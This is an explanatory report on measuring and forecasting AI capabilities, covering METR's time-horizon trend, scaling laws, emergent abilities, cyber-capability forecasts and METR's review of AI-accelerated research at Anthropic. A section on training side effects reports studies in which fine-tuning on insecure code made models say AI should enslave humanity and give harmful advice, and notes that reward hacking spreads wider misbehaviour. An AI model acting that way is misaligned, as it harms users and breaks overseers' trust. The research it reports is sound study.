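On 29 November 2026 ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, worked out how much such errors matter. METR treats each task's human time as an exact number, but it is often an average of a few attempts or an informed guess. The reanalysis carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time:

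- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR estimates a task's length by averaging the times of only the people who finish it. If two people finish in 2 and 8 hours and two others give up, METR records 4 hours, the geometric mean of the two finishing times, though the two who gave up would probably have needed longer. METR acknowledges that this makes its task lengths too short, which means it understates the length of tasks that models can complete.

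The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects all tasks by the same factor cancels out. Suppose three successive models have measured horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. If a typical worker needs 2.3 times as long as METR's testers, the true horizons are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, and each is still double the one before. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make the recent horizons too short and the true growth faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

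This answers part of Witkin's criticism. An unusual sample of engineers could easily make every horizon wrong by a factor of two, but it is unlikely to have created the trend. His complaint that the tasks are unrealistic is separate, because more accurate timing would not make them more like real jobs.

### Benchmark tasks and company work

In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR lists several ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. For example, a program can score every task, no task involves other AI agents, and few tasks punish a single mistake or require care with a limited resource. METR also checks its tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" found in real work. The average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than eight, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

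Figures from AI companies now give some idea of how much this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

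The investor and writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the famous charts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. He compares these figures with METR horizons estimated by a rule of thumb from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those estimates are roughly 6 and 9 hours, which is 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

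Part of this gap comes from whose working time defines a task's length. METR times capable engineers who are new to the task, and by the estimate Naam cites, an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. A job that takes METR's testers five hours might take an experienced OpenAI researcher half an hour. If the company figures reflect experts' times and the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 4 at Google and 3 at OpenAI. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolated from another index rather than measured by METR. A real gap probably remains, since OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

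Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. This conclusion depends a good deal on the choice of 80%. We can estimate a rough 50% horizon by applying METR's formula to the table above and treating each band as a single length, about 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 for the second. This horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but not dramatically so.

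On the same two curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. A curve drawn through two points is crude, and these 80% values lie far outside the bands. Still, the figures suggest that OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks while continuing to fail at some short ones. The 50% horizon is useful for judging whether an agent will sometimes finish an afternoon's work, but people who want to leave it alone with small jobs need the horizon at 80% or higher. Naam is right that those people have seen much less progress.

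### At the limit of the test

METR can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if the suite contains many tasks that the model fails. Suppose two models have horizons of 40 and 80 hours and the longest tasks take people 30 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the first model would complete about 56% of those tasks and the second about 70%. On ten such tasks, the second model would average between one and two more successes than the first, a difference that chance could easily hide.

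METR has repeatedly run into this problem. In January it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the enlarged suite, and its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee, David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that the measurement was extremely noisy. By May Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of the suite.

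Marcus replies that after a model reaches 50% on a test, the test can still measure its progress toward 80% or 95%. He is right, and stricter standards would keep the old tasks useful for longer. But they would measure how reliably a model completes tasks of known length, and a supervisor also needs to know the longest and most complicated task it might complete even once. An agent that breaks into a computer network on one attempt in five is dangerous despite failing on the other four.

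Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. To time a week-long task properly, METR would have to find several qualified people, have each spend a working week on it and discard the failed attempts. In the January suite, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. As models improve, their horizons therefore depend increasingly on estimates that nobody has checked against a person's work.

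This makes an absolute horizon a poor trigger for regulation. Suppose a law required extra safety checks for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. With an error of ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, a model measured at 40 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The growth rate is more useful for planning. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the same error shifts the date when models cross a given threshold by only about four months. Testers can also use the growth rate to estimate that a suite whose hardest tasks are ten times as long as the current horizon will last about a year.

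No comparable planning is possible for judgment, because METR has neither a scale in hours nor an established trend for it. People have to read and score each result, and they may disagree. One of the tasks on which models did poorly was designing evaluations of AI systems. METR's results suggest that in late 2026 models could complete a week of well-specified software work but could not yet design a test that METR's own staff wanted to use. This matters because overseers badly need such tests, and developers may hope that stronger models will help to test their successors.

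## Predicting what a model will be able to do

METR tests models that already exist. A developer about to pay for a huge training run wants to know beforehand what the model will be able to do, and so does anyone who has to prepare safeguards. Researchers can forecast one thing about such a model very well, its average error at predicting text.

### The error curve

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to a model's size, its data or the computation spent on training it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the form

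*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

Here *L* is the average error and *C* is the amount of computation. Researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from small training runs. Because *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as *C* grows. The second term, *c*, is the error that remains however much computation is used, because text is not perfectly predictable.

In an invented example, a small model has an error of 2.5, *c* is 1.5 and *b* is −0.05. Training with 10,000 times as much computation multiplies the part of the error above *c*, which is 1.0, by 10,000^(−0.05), or about 0.63, so the total error falls to about 2.13. OpenAI made this kind of forecast for GPT-4. It fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and, shortly after GPT-4's training run began, predicted the final error almost exactly.

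In the example, perplexity falls from about 12 to about 8. That is a real improvement, but we can't tell from it whether the larger model can add, translate Persian or find a bug.

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming skill, measured by its pass rate on a set of short problems called HumanEval, using models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation. The forecasts were good for most of the problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate for problems that small models almost never solve. However, overseers most need forecasts of the abilities that small models lack.

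### Sudden abilities

The best-known examples come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, but scores jumped at that size. For Google's LaMDA, the same jump came at 68 billion. Even someone who knew that the jump was coming could not have used one company's models to work out the size at which it would happen in another's.

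GPT-3 failed a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and OpenAI wrongly suspected that the model's basic design was the reason. Google later got better-than-chance results on the same test with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has *L* digits, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only if all of them are right. If the digits are independent, the score is about *p*^*L*. For five digits:

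| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but the all-or-nothing score makes it look as if it had suddenly learned to add. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time gets all five right only 0.24% of the time, so on a test of 100 questions it will probably score zero.

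Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in ability on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. When they instead counted wrong digits, GPT-3's scores on arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small versions did better than chance.

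Critics answer that a smooth score may not measure the ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth. On four-option questions whose right answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. The second model's error is half as large, although neither has learned anything about the questions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, jumps remain even under smoother scores.

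Schaeffer and his co-authors are probably right about much of the arithmetic, but this helps forecasters less than it seems to. Some answers are useful only if every part is right, such as a bank balance. Small errors in predicting the success rate per step also become large errors in predicting the overall result. If a task has 50 steps and the model cannot recover from a mistake, a success rate of 98% per step gives 36% overall, while 99% gives 61%. A developer would have to forecast the per-step rate to within a fraction of a percentage point to know whether the model will usually finish the task.

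### Luck in training

Some jumps also depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's starting parameter values, among other things. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing badly. The share of successes rose fairly gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model per size could still see a sudden jump because one run happened to fail and the next succeeded.

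Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring had not created them. They saw a similar pattern when they reset part of a small language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions, but those runs differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the required format, which is a minor skill. No one knows whether the largest models vary this much, because training one many times would be far too expensive. A careful forecast would therefore give the probability that the next model will have an ability.

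Monitoring a model's internals during training may help predict what it will be able to do. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports successful forecasts of when "induction heads" would appear in individual training runs. These are small mechanisms that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, once "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared, they make "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". The result is more convincing because the researchers set their criterion for success in advance and tested it blind. However, they knew which mechanism to look for, and nobody has identified a comparable early sign of the ability to break into a computer network.

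### How often do scores follow a trend?

Researchers disagree about how common predictable abilities are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check whether scores improved smoothly as text-prediction error fell. Scores improved smoothly on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

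Small choices in the experiment also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one research team's models followed a clean curve while the scores of another team's models went up and down, although the tasks and some of the training text were the same. On another test, Lourie and colleagues found that one team's models showed no trend because they were too similar to one another. The 39% figure therefore applies to one set of experiments, and better methods might raise it.

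A team at Apple got much better results by controlling the experiment more tightly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used a single recipe and predicted the score *Q* directly from the computation *C*:

−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

For example, if a model scores 50% and *α* is 0.2, ten times the computation should give about 65%. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first adjust the score for guessing. They fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics.

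This is impressive, but the curve was fitted only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. So the method can forecast how an ability will grow once a model has begun to show it, but it cannot predict the appearance of an ability that the model has shown no sign of. The same limit applies to the method in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier ones. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for an ordinary curve.

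Further training after text prediction makes forecasts harder still. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score a developer can hope to reach with a given amount of initial computation. Using thousands of openly available models, they drew a line for each benchmark that 98% of models should fall below, then checked whether newer models also fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks they did, to within two percentage points. In competition mathematics, newer models kept crossing the line, so the same computation produced higher scores than before. A forecast based on computation alone would have been too low in this field, where developers were improving their methods quickly.

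### Forecasts and what happened

The best score on a benchmark can rise quickly, as it did on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model scored about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after the model solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different versions of the test. For the newer version, Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to solve, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so faulty problems cannot explain the 5% score.

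A correct forecast of general progress would not have been enough to predict this increase in Tier 4 scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by about 14 points a year, or 16 points over those 14 months. If Tier 4 scores had risen with the index as slowly as WeirdML scores do, they would have gone from 5% to 16%, and at ARC-AGI's steeper rate they would have reached 62%. The actual increase was larger than either. When nearly every model scores close to zero, a forecaster has little evidence of how steeply scores will rise with the index.

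Panels of human forecasters have also tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. In a survey from April and May, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. FRI has concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

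That is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does, but not to replace 2050 with any particular year. The panel's definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so someone who underestimated progress in mathematics could still be right about nursing administration or diplomacy.

Shorter forecasts can fail too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives its changing estimates:

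| Date | Estimated doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| spring 2026 | two new models well above both trends | unclear |

AISI had checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This was a sensible check, but it could only show that no single past model had determined the trend. The next two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did far better than the trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because it had few tasks hard enough to test them. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

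AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare them over time, and it warns that the limit understates what they can do. Without it, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

### Was Mythos Preview trained to hack?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model could find complex weaknesses in software, turn them into attack tools and combine these into a complete break-in. For this reason Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, many of which used the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

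Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. General improvements could make a model good at hacking, because tracing why a program crashes requires much of the same knowledge as making it crash on purpose.

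The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts this explanation. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), he suspects that the improvement came mainly from explicit reinforcement learning, rather than from a research breakthrough or a larger round of text prediction. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published the training data. The two explanations may also overlap, since a large collection of checkable programming tasks could easily include many that involve finding faults in code.

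If Anthropic's account is right, any developer that improves its model's coding may also make it good at hacking without trying to. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This offers some support for Anthropic's account, because two companies reaching a similar level within weeks suggests a common cause, though both could have trained their models for hacking.

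### Side effects of training on one task

Mythos Preview's skill was at least close to what Anthropic was trying to improve, but training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a specialised set of examples. In these, an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without mentioning them. The researchers then talked to the model about other things.

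According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time, as intended. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, ones that conflict with human values, to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model might reply that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

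*Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier version by Betley and colleagues, used control experiments to narrow down the cause. Secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did insecure code when the examples gave a harmless reason for it, such as a lesson on computer security. Insecure code was therefore not enough by itself. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user such code. A developer who screened training data by looking only at the code could not tell the harmful set from the one with a harmless reason.

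The 20% comes from questions the researchers selected, so it does not mean one in five ordinary conversations would go wrong. They found the effect in several models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets the effect as erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which would mean the bad behaviour was partly there already.

Other follow-up work examines why the change spreads. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an anonymous summary of that work, reports that a model reaches a lower training error by becoming bad in general than by becoming bad in one narrow way. If so, training favours a simple change that covers every example, much as it does when a model learns addition as a rule. The summary also mentions a survey, registered before the experiment, in which AI safety experts failed to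 predict the result. This source is weak, but the experts' surprise is easy to believe, since few people would test a programming model by asking it about philosophy.

Researchers have found that models can also start to misbehave more widely after learning to exploit loopholes in how their tasks are scored, which is known as reward hacking. This is more worrying in practice because it can happen without anyone supplying bad examples. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that one possible protection, training the model on specially written documents, did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

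### Which forecasts to rely on

A developer can reasonably plan around forecasts of average error, and of average benchmark scores for a model several times larger than its last one, provided the training recipe stays the same. A trend over many tasks is also useful for a few months ahead, with a wide margin for the kind of surprise AISI had. Developers have much less reason to rely on a forecast that a particular dangerous ability will be absent, that it will arrive in a given year, or that training on one task will leave behaviour elsewhere unchanged, so they have to test the model itself for these.

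They also have to test it more than once. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one under the same name. The newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, one of which no model had finished before.

In 2023 OpenAI proposed improving forecasts by registering predictions of various abilities before each large training run, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Published predictions with probabilities would let outsiders see which abilities a company can foresee and which have surprised it.

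## METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic

Forecasts based on past progress fail if the pace of development changes. AI could change that pace, because language models now write much of the code and help run experiments at the companies that build them. If each model speeds up work on the next, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared tests or rules for them. For example, if regulators expect such an ability once models gain another 14 points on some index, an increase in pace from 7 to 14 points a year would cut their time to prepare from two years to one.

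In autumn 2026, METR investigated whether AI had sped up research at Anthropic, and by how much. Such a speedup is more modest than the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. METR concluded in its report of 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

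### An outside team inside the company

METR had been working towards this kind of access for a year. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at whole companies, rather than one model at a time. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had published in February about the risks of automated research, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company expected progress to keep accelerating, so earlier in the year it began the process that led to the new investigation.

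According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and headcount, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not ask to use the unreleased models, so they had to rely on Anthropic's measurements of them.

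Anthropic turned down a few requests for data and, midway through the investigation, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised the redactions. Any auditor that needs the permission of the company it audits has this problem, even after disclosing it.

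### Comparing two growth rates

METR's main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. It then estimated how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 and divided one rate by the other:

rate ratio = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

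In an invented example, the index stands at 120 in October 2023, 134 in October 2025 and 147.3 in October 2026. It rose by 7 points a year over the first two years and by 13.3 in the third, so the ratio is 13.3 / 7 = 1.9. METR's actual estimate is also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version, that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. The ratio compares rates of progress, so it does not mean that the models became 1.9 times as capable or that the pace will double again.

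The ratio is sensitive to both ends of the timeline. If the newest model's score in the example were 3 points too high, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 had been slower than usual, and its normal pace was 9.5 points a year, the ratio would be 1.4. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

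The choice of scale matters even more. Doubling the size of every point would double both rates and leave their ratio unchanged, but stretching only the top of the scale would raise the ratio. To place models on the index, METR has to assume how difficulty is distributed across benchmark tasks. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which assumption is right.

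| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| AECI, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The benchmarks alone are therefore good evidence that Anthropic sped up somewhat, but weak evidence that its pace doubled. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Its team disagreed, though most of those who worked on the project settled on a factor of about two.

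The index also favours tasks whose results people or programs can check, and these are the tasks on which models have improved fastest. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". It also gives reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Two of these appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening: some growth rates have recently risen further, and growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

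### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, AI would account for 80 percentage points of the increase, and without it the pace would have risen 20%. If the pace had risen only 30%, AI would account for 24 points. Anthropic's researchers did not agree on a figure, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

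METR is confident that the doubling was not caused by faster growth in training computation, which would have been the simplest explanation. Companies normally have to keep increasing their resources just to maintain their pace, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. A doubling without faster growth in computation therefore suggests that something else grew a great deal. AI labour and new training methods are both obvious candidates.

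The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that a new training method could explain why Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the industry's speed-up in 2024 coincided with the rise of reasoning models. nostalgebraist says that the 2024 speed-up was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

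This explains the timing well, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. A one-off change of method should produce a faster but steady pace, while help from AI should keep raising the pace as the models improve. METR says some growth rates have recently risen further, which supports the AI explanation, but readers would need the underlying figures to judge how strongly.

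METR found that AI mostly helps people at Anthropic work faster. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### Anthropic's own measures

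Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people voted with emoji and probably gave their answers little thought. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised similar doubts about an earlier figure, including what exactly employees were asked and how long they spent answering.

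Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. Suppose half the time on a project goes into work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and half into waiting for training runs that AI does not speed up. The whole project then goes about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)). However good the AI became, the project could never go more than twice as fast unless the waiting also got shorter.

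Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used the figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and every economic model he tried showed coding agents alone more than doubling each person's research output. Others at METR disagree with him, and the assumption is doubtful because AI can easily write more lines than a job needs.

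A third measure is the share of AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from the company's data and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the remaining research may be harder to hand over than the parts Claude already leads.

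### The August report and the warning threshold

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

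The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But a reader of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below 2, when the company itself was unsure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November report, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

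Anthropic's published estimate of the speed-up rose quickly that autumn, from at least 1.5 times in the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. Outsiders who followed only public releases would therefore have seen less of the acceleration, and seen it later.

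Many well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher known for his work on AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and says it is not confident.

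### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and kept control of its conclusions. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. The public version lists the kinds of evidence that Anthropic removed, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

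McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The second reason is serious, because a published list of what speeds up AI research would help every competitor. That is a reason to keep the list from competitors, but a second group of evaluators could still check METR's reasoning under the same confidentiality. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

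In September, separately from METR's investigation, Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company on a continuing basis, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These "embedded" evaluators could notice a change within weeks, whereas METR's team came for a single study and published after it had ended. How useful they are to outsiders will depend on what they are allowed to publish, and on whether the company can withdraw a question it has already agreed to, as Anthropic did with the check on its computing power.

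### Calls to slow down

In an essay of 12 September, while METR was still investigating, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Donald Trump did not. At the end of September, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

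Both Amodei and his critics could use METR's findings. The doubled pace strengthens his case that safety work needs more time, but his own company had doubled it, and some safety researchers called Anthropic's position contradictory. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November. Amodei could reply that he asked for coordination because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind, but that would not explain why Anthropic could not say more precisely how fast it was going.

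Others think the result is weak evidence about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in late November, Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data on everyday tasks as detailed as OpenAI's and Google's, which show much slower gains than benchmarks do. This is a fair criticism of conclusions drawn from the AECI alone, but it does less to weaken METR's claim about the pace of model development, because an assistant that often fails can still speed up a researcher who checks its work.

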